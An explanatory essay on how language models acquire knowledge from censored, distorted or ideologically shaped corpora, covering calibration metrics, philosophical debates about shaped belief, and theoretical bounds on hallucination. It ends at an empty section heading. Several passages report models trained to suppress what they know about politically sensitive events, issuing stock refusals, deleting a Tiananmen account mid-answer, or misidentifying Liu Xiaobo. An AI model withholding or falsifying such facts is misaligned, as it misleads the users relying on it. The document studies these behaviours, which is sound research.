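# Reliable judgment from incomplete or ideologically shaped training data

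## How learned models acquire knowledge and what reliable judgment means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. To build one, developers collect a very large body of text, the training corpus, and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit that text. They do not enter facts by hand; most of what the finished model can state about history, medicine or law comes from the corpus. Any such corpus leaves things out, repeats falsehoods and carries the values of the people who wrote it or controlled its publication. How far anyone can rely on the model's conclusions depends on what is wrong with the text and on what "rely" means.

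### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

In pretraining, the first stage, the training program feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program then calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. To reduce it, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Many repetitions produce a base model, whose probabilities approximate the distribution of text in the corpus.

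A language model acquires knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. When a sentence begins "The capital of Mongolia is", the model's prediction error is lower if it puts most of its probability on "Ulaanbaatar", so training adjusts its parameters in that direction. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a corpus of invented biographies and measures a model's knowledge by how well it predicts the tokens that state a detail of someone's life. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from a corpus into a model, shows a model gaining knowledge in its first 20,000 training steps, then both learning and forgetting facts as training continues.

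The training penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so false sentences change the model's parameters just as true ones do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models can replicate. They also prove that a base model fitted in the usual way would make some errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

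Gaps in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that benefited from the blocking of Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China, are an example of a fault at this stage. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) lists subjects that had pages on Chinese Wikipedia but not on Baidu Baike, including the June 4th Incident (the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989) and the activist Chen Guangcheng. According to the paper, outsiders cannot tell how many of these pages are missing because of censorship. Whatever the reason, a model trained only on Baidu Baike would not have those pages to learn from.

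Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Developers give it examples of good answers, or have people or other models rate its answers and then adjust its numbers to make higher-rated answers more likely. Kalai and colleagues credit this stage with removing some inherited errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers can also use it to make a model withhold information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models trained to censor sensitive subjects, such as the Great Leap Forward, still occasionally answer correctly, so the knowledge is present and the training suppresses it. The censorship may also happen outside the model. Fortune (2025) described the DeepSeek app typing out an account of the Tiananmen massacre, then deleting it and displaying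 a stock refusal.

When a user asks a question, a retrieval system searches the web or a store of documents and gives the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Switching search off cut accuracy by 31 to 46%. Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or no useful source. When the models had the right page, they almost always extracted the right answer.

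So faults at this stage usually come from what the search returns. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study of chatbots that sometimes cite Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated the models. Such citations can appear simply because credible pages on the subject are missing. They don't seem to be typical, since *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources assistants cited were highly credible, though Qwen Chat relied more than the others on unrated sources.

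### Gap, distortion and contested value

Three different problems with what a model has learned are easy to confuse. The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 is a good test case for telling them apart. Millions of people died, especially in Ukraine, after the state forced peasants onto collective farms and requisitioned their grain. Three hypothetical training corpora could each treat these deaths differently.

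A training corpus has a gap when it does not state something true, such as when no text in it mentions a famine that occurred. A model trained on this corpus might admit ignorance, invent an answer, or infer part of the truth from other evidence. Population totals that are lower than expected and a sudden fall in births would let a careful reader suspect a catastrophe, but not name a particular village that died out.

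In another corpus, the newspapers report good harvests throughout. This is a distortion, a systematic difference between what is written in the corpus and what is true, caused by either false statements or selection. Soviet grain statistics are a real example. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) compares official figures for 1928 to 1940 with revised figures from the late Soviet period and Western estimates, which are lower. The paper's numbers imply a discrepancy of roughly 10 million tonnes on a harvest of about 65 million. It also cites an argument that Stalin did not know the true harvest during the famine, in which case even the government's internal papers would have contained the error.

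Selective accounts are harder to catch than false ones because every sentence in them can be true. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 contested events, wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each, and had other models judge how close an answer came to either. Of the answers that departed from the factual account, only 0.8 to 4.2%, depending on the model, endorsed the revisionist one outright. Softening or omission was much more common and made up 54.5% of such answers from GPT-4.1-mini. Their example is an answer that describes a state-made famine as "agricultural difficulties".

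The last corpus reports the deaths accurately but excuses them as justified by industrialisation. Informed people disagree about how to weigh the lives of one generation against the security or prosperity of the next, and no further fact would settle the disagreement, which makes this a contested value. But such excuses tend to come with factual claims that can be false, such as that grain exports paid for the factories or that no other policy would have worked.

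Measured differences between models often concern values of this sort. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and then judged how favourable the descriptions were. The results varied with the region a model came from and the language of the question. These differences don't show that any of the models is wrong.

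One question can involve more than one of these problems. A list of sensitive historical subjects in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) states as fact that the famine in Soviet Ukraine was man-made, but says that whether to classify it as genocide is still debated. That debate is partly about what Stalin's government intended, where a missing document could matter a great deal, and partly about how the word "genocide" should apply, where no document would help.

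The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Adding the missing text fills a gap, but a distortion becomes more entrenched if the new text comes from the same newspapers. Neither addition resolves a disagreement about values, where the most one can reasonably ask of a model is to describe the disagreement accurately and state openly which value underlies any verdict.

From a model's answers alone, a gap in its knowledge can look just like a fact its developers trained it to withhold. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions on Chinese politics. One Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. It might have done so because it had no information about him or because it was trained to avoid discussing him. Pan and Xu think both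 causes contribute, since years of censorship have left some events largely absent from Chinese digital text and regulation requires companies to restrict answers. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised refusals, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that missing text is not the only cause. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu claim no causal link.

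### Four measurable properties

If a model answers a set of questions and gives a probability that each answer is right, we can measure its reliability in four ways.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. The standard comparison, which Kalai and colleagues also use, is with a weather forecaster: of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, about 30% should be wet. They reproduce results for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. (Calibration to the text is a different thing from calibration to the world, and where the corpus is distorted the two come apart.)

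Another part of reliable judgment is the ability to tell sure cases from unsure ones. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measure this by the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

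Abstention is declining to answer because confidence is too low. Two numbers describe it: coverage, the fraction of questions that get an answer, and selective risk, the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Both are needed because a model that never answers makes no mistakes but is useless. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for an error, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

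The Brier score combines calibration with the separation of sure from unsure cases. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of answers, $p_i$ is the confidence attached to answer *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and attaching 50% confidence to every answer gives a score of 0.25.

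If model A is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 70%, its score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Model B is also right 70% of the time, but it gives 90% confidence on half the questions and 50% on the rest, and it is right at those rates. It scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.17. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but B does better because its confidence separates the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

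Model C gives the same answers as B but understates its confidence in each one by twenty points. It scores 0.21, the same as A, but for a different reason.

| Model | Confidence given | Accuracy | Brier score | ROC AUC | Answers released at an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% throughout | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 90% on half, 50% on half | 70% | 0.17 | 0.74 | half, of which 10% are wrong |
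| C | 70% on half, 30% on half | 70% | 0.21 | 0.74 | none |

C needs only a correction to its confidence scale, whereas A needs more information. The Brier score can't distinguish these two problems, which is why Terven and colleagues warn that a better Brier score alone doesn't show better calibration.

These numbers apply to the type of question tested and can change sharply for other types. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested averaged 89 to 91% accuracy for five of the six regional news services and 79% for Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Models with 88 to 96% accuracy on well-formed questions fell to between 19 and 70% when the question contained a subtle false premise. The ability to abstain when appropriate doesn't necessarily transfer to other questions either. Terven and colleagues used one set of trivia questions to train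 a component that decides which answers to release, and it beat a simpler confidence filter on new questions from that set. On a second set, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers.

An overall test score can hide the errors that a shaped corpus causes. If a history test has a thousand questions and twenty of them concern the famine, a model can get all twenty wrong and lose only two percentage points. Its score would still look fine, even though it had failed on the one subject where somebody had controlled the text.

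### Which judgments have a ground truth

Each of these measures needs a ground truth, an independently established answer against which to score a judgment. Ground truth already exists for some judgments, such as those about a sum, a chemical symbol or the date of a decree. It also exists for the 1932 harvest, within the error of the best reconstructions. For much of history, the ground truth is only as good as the scholarship behind it. Ortu and colleagues do not call their factual accounts definitive, because no professional historian helped write them, and five people who independently rated a sample of 30 answers agreed only moderately.

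A forecast, such as a prediction of next year's grain harvest, can't be scored until the outcome is known, but then anyone can score it. The delay is useful because a corpus collected before the event can't contain its outcome. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, however, since one failure at 70% confidence proves very little.

Judgments about contested values can never be checked against a known answer, and in practice neither can some factual judgments. Whether Soviet industry would have grown as fast without collectivisation presumably has an answer, but nobody can run the experiment. In such cases researchers can still check a judgment's factual premises and its consistency. For instance, they can test whether a model applies the same standard to famines under governments praised in its corpus as to famines under governments condemned in it.

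Researchers study the trustworthiness of learned models using several kinds of evidence, each suited to different questions. Philosophers ask whether anyone who learned from a shaped body of knowledge has good reason to trust the result. Theorists derive mathematical limits, such as how many errors a model must make given what its corpus lacks or misstates. In controlled training experiments, researchers put known errors or false beliefs into the training text and see which ones survive. These experiments provide strong evidence of cause, but often in artificial settings. Researchers also use models with a known gap, such as those trained only on text from before a fixed date, to test whether a model can reach a truth that its corpus does not contain. Observation and audits of deployed systems show how controlled or slanted text has affected the models people actually use, but provide weaker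 evidence of cause. Trials of corrections test whether a particular change to a model's confidence or to the documents it receives improves its answers, and for which questions.

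## Philosophical arguments about judging from a shaped body of knowledge

Where a person lives can shape what they believe. Someone in the Soviet Union who followed the 1932 harvest only through the newspapers would have thought it was a good one. Most people hold some beliefs that were shaped in a similar, if milder, way, such as political views they got from their parents or positions they learned from their teachers. Philosophers have asked whether discovering this about a belief should make a person less confident in it, and what that person can do about it with only the beliefs they already have.

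### The argument from irrelevant influences

*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a belief whose cause is also a good reason for it. White believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because White remembers that the child's name is Owen. An irrelevant influence, by contrast, helps to explain why someone believes a claim but has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen supplied the best-known example, which Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, retells. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. (The distinction separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried",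 from sentences whose truth depends on how the world is.) Written out as an argument, his worry runs like this:

1. I accept the distinction because I studied at Oxford.
2. The fact that I studied at Oxford has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.
3. I should doubt any belief that I hold because of something with no bearing on its truth.
4. So I should doubt the distinction.

Cohen could grant the first two premises. The third is too strong, because irrelevant factors influence practically everything anyone believes, and a rule against every belief can't help anyone decide which ones to keep. But rejecting the premise without replacing it would also be a mistake. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin came close to doing this when he argued that if Cohen's reasons are good, Cohen can count his education as luck and keep his beliefs. Vavova answers that this rule would let a woman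 ignore the discovery that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine.

According to Vavova, White thinks any force the argument has comes from disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that capable people at Harvard reject what he accepts. Vavova objects that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, yet anyone who found out about the brainwashing would have reason to doubt their beliefs. This objection seems right for a censored society, because an effective censor removes the disagreement without weakening the reason for doubt.

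Vavova derives her own replacement for the third premise from an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. You conclude that they do, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues inclined them to, and that they can't disclose which group you were in. It would be absurd to reply that because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been in the half that saw no cues.

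Vavova puts your chance of having seen the cues at 50% for simplicity, but it could easily be higher, because being convinced may itself be a sign that the cues worked on you. If each group had 50 people, and all 50 who saw the cues became convinced but only 10 of the others did, then 50 of the 60 convinced people, or 83%, would have seen the cues.

Vavova draws from this case the principle that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about a claim, you must revise your confidence in it as far as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the claim itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. Vavova includes "as far as you can" because people sometimes learn that something has influenced them without learning in which direction, and then they can't correct for it. Vavova rejects a stricter principle, on which you must doubt a claim unless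 you have independent reason to think you are reliable about it. Nobody could satisfy that principle, since nobody can rule out on independent grounds that they are a brain in a vat.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, argues instead that an irrelevant influence calls for doubt only if it may have made you break your own standards of reasoning. He gives the example of a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgment while leaving the sufferer feeling fine. She should lose confidence in the calculation even if it happens to be correct. If Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, and students at each are less critical of their own professors' arguments, Cohen is in the pilot's position. If the two schools teach different standards and every student applies them perfectly,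 Elga thinks Cohen can keep his belief. Any remaining unease is the general sceptical worry that a set of beliefs can be coherent and stable but still unjustified, which Cohen already had before he thought about Harvard.

Elga supports this with the case of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby to decide whether to give her a drug that makes arguments for God seem persuasive. When she sees a video of the toss, she should accept that the coin shaped her considered opinion about God, but she will still have one. Elga argues that if a reasonable person could never stand by an opinion she traced to a coin toss, then no reasonable person could ever discover that her way of forming opinions came from one, a conclusion he finds absurd.

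Vavova's treatment of Cohen's actual situation is hard to reconcile with this. Cohen thought the two schools trained philosophers equally well. If there is a fact about the distinction, one school is misleading its students, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard, so he should become less confident. On factual questions Vavova's verdict seems better, because a split between two equally good schools is information about this particular subject that the general sceptic doesn't have.

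This argument depends on there being a fact to get wrong. There may be no such fact about a contested value, and permissivists hold that even on some factual matters the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational, as when a jury divides over a difficult case. Vavova replies that a person can still violate their own standards, through bias or wishful thinking, and that evidence of an irrelevant influence can reveal this. Someone who excuses a famine under their own government but condemns a similar one abroad violates their own standards in this way, whether or not there is a fact about which verdict is correct.

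The reader of Soviet newspapers is in a worse position than Cohen, who at least knew what Harvard taught. Whether she can have an independent reason for doubt depends on what the censors left in. Vavova requires the reason to be independent only of the doubted belief and its support, not of the person's whole upbringing. In one variation on the story, Cohen learns how charismatic teachers influence students from a psychology course he took only because he went to Oxford, and he may still use what he learned. Similarly, the newspapers might report that the state punishes officials who miss their grain quotas. That would give their reader a reason, independent of the harvest figures, to expect them to be inflated.

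A more thorough censor would cut those reports too. The reader would then have no independent reason to doubt what she has read about the harvest, so Vavova's principle would not require her to. Vavova allows that someone can be perfectly rational and totally inaccurate, as this reader would be. The reply to the argument therefore shows that she isn't irrational, but it doesn't make her beliefs any more likely to be true. Anyone who wants to rely on her judgment needs to learn about the censor from another source.

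### Circularity and piecemeal repair

She might try to check the newspapers by reading more of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) uses eyesight as an example. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and I look to check, I rely on eyesight too. I could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs. If I argue instead that the senses must be reliable because predictions based on them succeed, I need the senses to find out that the predictions succeeded.

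Alston's track-record argument starts from a list of individual beliefs, each recorded as true, and concludes that sense experience is reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, as it would be in a plainly circular argument, but the person making the argument has taken it for granted in filling in the list. Alston calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from it. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but says he hasn't proved this and that some argument from pure reason might yet succeed.

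An obvious objection to using a source to establish its own reliability is that a bad source can pass the test. If a crystal ball were used to check its own earlier predictions and confirmed them all, it would have a perfect record. But a source can also fail by contradicting itself, in which case at least one of its claims must be false. Self-checking is therefore better at exposing faults than at ruling them out.

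Some philosophers don't regard the circularity as fatal. Alston describes his results as mostly optimistic, and many current theories of knowledge allow people to gain justified beliefs from circular arguments. Using perception to check perception is excusable because people have nothing else to check it with. That excuse doesn't apply to newspapers, which aren't a basic source in Alston's sense, because a reader could in principle check their reports by visiting a granary. A reader who is forbidden to travel can't do this, but that obstacle is practical rather than philosophical, and in some ways easier to remove.

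Reading a second newspaper helps only if it adds something to the first. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes more confident of the headline with each copy. Followers who repeat whatever their guru tells them add as little as the extra copies do. Agreement also counts for less if you picked your advisers because they agreed with you, even if each of them reached the view alone. Nguyen allows that agreement can still count for something when people share sources. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons for trusting the specialists who have, so their agreement is some evidence. Still, there is a formal limit to what any number of judges can add when they share the same evidence.

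Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, was more hopeful that people could improve their knowledge from the inside. In an essay from the early 1930s, he compared them to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They replace one plank while standing on the others, without first having to prove that the whole ship is sound. Similarly, the newspaper reader could doubt the harvest figures while still trusting arithmetic, the length of the bread queues and the published number of births.

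People can assess one of their beliefs this way only if they have others that don't depend on it. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left with which to assess it, and Vavova's principle doesn't settle his case. Few real bodies of knowledge rest on a single belief like this. Even a controlled press prints railway timetables, which don't depend on what it reports about the harvest.

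To repair her beliefs, a reader also has to notice that something is wrong with them. If the records show that births fell but the reported harvest didn't, she can see the conflict. But if the censors adjusted the birth figures to match, her beliefs fit together and she finds nothing to repair, which is a practical example of Elga's coherent but unjustified state. Even when she discovers that an official figure is false, she needs better evidence to find the true one.

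Philosophical argument can show that piecemeal repair needs all this, but it takes empirical research to find out how much of what a particular press published was false, and whether its censors were careful enough to keep the falsehoods consistent with each other.

### Absent voices and distrusted voices

New information does not help people who reject it. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which popular discussion conflates. An epistemic bubble is a network that covers a subject inadequately because it leaves out relevant voices. His example is a person whose acquaintances are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, who keep him well informed about opera and ballet but never mention that his country is sliding into fascism. A bubble can form by accident, though Nguyen also lists state censorship among its causes.

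Members of an echo chamber trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, even if they hear outsiders every day. The beliefs they must share to belong include reasons for that distrust. Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Frank Cappella's study of Fox News and the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Jamieson and Cappella argue that Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole and gave his followers an advance explanation for why anyone would contradict him.

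Exposure to a new source can therefore affect people differently. Suppose two people each put the probability of a famine at 5%, and both see a foreign newspaper that reports one. The first has never come across a foreign newspaper before. She thinks such a report is ten times as likely if there is a famine as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, her odds go from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. The second has been taught that foreign newspapers make up famines when there are none. He thinks the report is equally likely either way, so he stays at 5%. If his leaders warned him that such a report would appear, he may even trust them more afterwards, because they predicted it correctly.

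The second reader hasn't reasoned badly from what he believes. Nguyen stresses that good intellectual habits can lead people in an echo chamber further astray, and that some of them grew up there and aren't fully responsible for the result. Nguyen thinks escape may require a radical rebooting of a person's whole system of belief. Replacing one plank wouldn't be enough, because the damage is in how the person judges which planks to accept. Vavova's principle offers little help either, because the second reader has learned to ignore the people who could give him an independent reason for doubt. Evidence he can see for himself, such as empty shops, might work better.

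Philosophers disagree about whether these structures are bad in themselves. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (Sheeks, 2022) presents what Sheeks considers the strongest case that they are not. Astronomers, for example, rightly distrust astrologers before hearing them. The important question is whether the outsiders have earned the distrust, and a member who asks only insiders about that runs into Alston's circularity again. Nguyen's argument explains how exposure could backfire, but experiments are needed to establish how often it does and how firmly an implanted belief resists contrary evidence.

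### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that ethical values enter science itself when scientists decide whether they have enough evidence to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to judge whether it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

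The effect of the costs is easy to calculate. Suppose that a relief agency must decide whether to send grain to a district that may be starving, and that missing a famine costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Let $p$ be the probability of famine. Sending the grain has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 1$, and holding it back has an expected cost of $p \times 9$. Sending is the better choice when

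$$9p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

The agency should sometimes send grain even when it thinks there is probably no famine. If sending unneeded grain were as bad as failing to respond to a famine, the threshold for sending it would be a 50% chance of famine.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. This argument defends the value-free ideal, the view that ethical values should play no part in a scientist's weighing of evidence. Reporting probabilities also lets people use one finding for decisions with different stakes. A 15% probability that officials starved a district is enough for a relief agency to act on, but far too low for a court to convict them.

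Rudner had anticipated this argument. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% accepts the claim that the probability is 15%, again on evidence that might have been stronger. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a second hypothesis about it, and the debate tends to stop there.

Heather Douglas went further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by examining how scientists produce their data. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of them borderline, and experts who examined the same slides on different occasions reached different counts. Suppose that 20 slides out of 100 plainly show tumours and another 10 might. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides reports a rate of 30%, and one who leaves them out reports 20%. Counting them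 raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a danger. Either way, the pathologist has chosen between these risks before Jeffrey's decision-maker sees any probability.

Douglas lets values affect how much evidence a person demands but forbids using them as evidence, so scientists still can't believe whatever suits them. For example, the fact that a bad harvest would embarrass a minister is no reason to think the harvest was good. Jeffrey's division of labour still seems sensible when several people will use the same judgment, as long as whoever reports the probability also reports the borderline calls behind it.

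However, weighing the consequences of each mistake doesn't correct a distorted probability. Suppose honest newspapers would have led the agency to put the chance of famine at 15%, but controlled ones led it to 5%. It will apply the 10% rule correctly and keep the grain in the warehouse. It could lower its threshold to allow for the censorship, but to choose the right threshold it would need to know how far the newspapers had shifted its estimate, and it can't work that out from the consequences.

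## What theory says about missing facts

Under certain conditions, a simple count gives a good estimate of how much is missing from a corpus, though nobody can list the missing facts just by reading it. Theorists have used that estimate to derive a minimum rate at which a particular kind of model must produce false statements about a particular kind of fact. Their results assume that nobody has tampered with the corpus.

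### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, taken at random from a larger source such as all published biographies and obituaries. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but 200 people's birthdays appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is that about 200/1,000, or 20%, of further statements from the source would give the birthday of someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. Statisticians call the probability of drawing such a statement the missing mass.

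This works because the statements in the corpus and the next new statement are all random draws from the same source. If you remove one statement from the corpus at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 200 whose birthday doesn't appear in the other 999. The next new statement should be unfamiliar about as often.

The estimate gets better as the corpus grows. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee, valid for any source, that the estimate has a 95% probability of being within 16 percentage points of the true missing mass for 1,000 statements, and within about half a point for a million. It estimates the share of future statements whose facts are missing from the corpus, not the share of people. Because biographers mention famous people more often, the corpus could lack the birthdays of far more than 20% of the people in the source.

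### A minimum rate of false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the missing mass to explain why pretrained models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. One example is "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard that predicts text well should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", because people write such sentences. But a model that makes up such sentences will nearly always be wrong about who ate what. A good predictor has to give some probability to lunches it has never read about, and when it generates text, most of that probability goes to lunches that never happened.

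Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MF is the monofact rate, the share of training statements that appear exactly once, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Miscalibration here concerns how often statements occur, not the confidence a model expresses. If a model is calibrated, each probability it assigns equals the average frequency in the source of all the statements given that probability. The last two terms are small when the corpus is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so a calibrated model's hallucination rate is then at least roughly the monofact rate. If half of all statements about lunches appear only once, about half of the model's statements about lunches should be false.

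The 300 is a problem for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and a monofact rate of 20% guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues, a group that includes Vempala, proved a stronger version in 2025 that also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

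Here err is the model's error rate, and $s$ is the singleton rate, the share of the $N$ training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the corpus. $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4 and the bound is useless.

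For large corpora, no proof could raise this minimum by much. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random among the possible answers to other questions. Its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most a small allowance for chance.

### Generating text and recognising valid statements

The 2025 bound comes from a more general result, that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which each item is a statement and the question is "Is this valid?" Half the items come from the source and are all valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. We look up the probability it gives to each statement and count its answer as "valid" if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

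$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a statement.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the is-it-valid test that it gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of plausible errors.
- $\delta$ concerns the statements that the model accepts as valid. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the source.

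Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often. A model has learned 80 of them, and for each of the other 20 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1/100, far above the threshold of 1/36,400, and each possible date for the other people 1/36,500, just below the threshold. It therefore rejects all the errors, but also the 20 true birthdays it hasn't learned. It misclassifies 20% of the valid half and none of the error half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The 80 statements it accepts have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the source, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

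The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. If the model accepts an error, it must generate that error with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, over twice the error's weight in the test. If it rejects valid statements, like the 20 birthdays, their total probability in the source is twice their weight in the test. The model must put the same total, to within $\delta$, on the statements it rejects. But it gives each of them at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total can be on valid statements, and the rest is on errors.

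In this proof, Kalai and colleagues assume that the corpus contains no false sentences, and they expect the error rate to be higher with real corpora. The model still makes errors because it assigns probability to statements that weren't in the corpus and can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model assigns too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up their probabilities would reduce its training loss, and if it assigns too much, scaling them down would. So the training that makes a model good at predicting text also pushes it towards these errors.

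The inequality allows a model to avoid errors by predicting the source badly. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. It gives a probability of 1 to a sentence that hardly ever appears in the source, so $\delta$ is close to 1. It also rejects every true birthday, so $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is about 1, and the minimum error rate falls to zero. A model that only repeats the 80 birthdays it has learned also makes no errors. It gives them 100% of its probability instead of 80%, so $\delta$ is 0.2, which again reduces the minimum to zero.

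### Arbitrary and systematic facts

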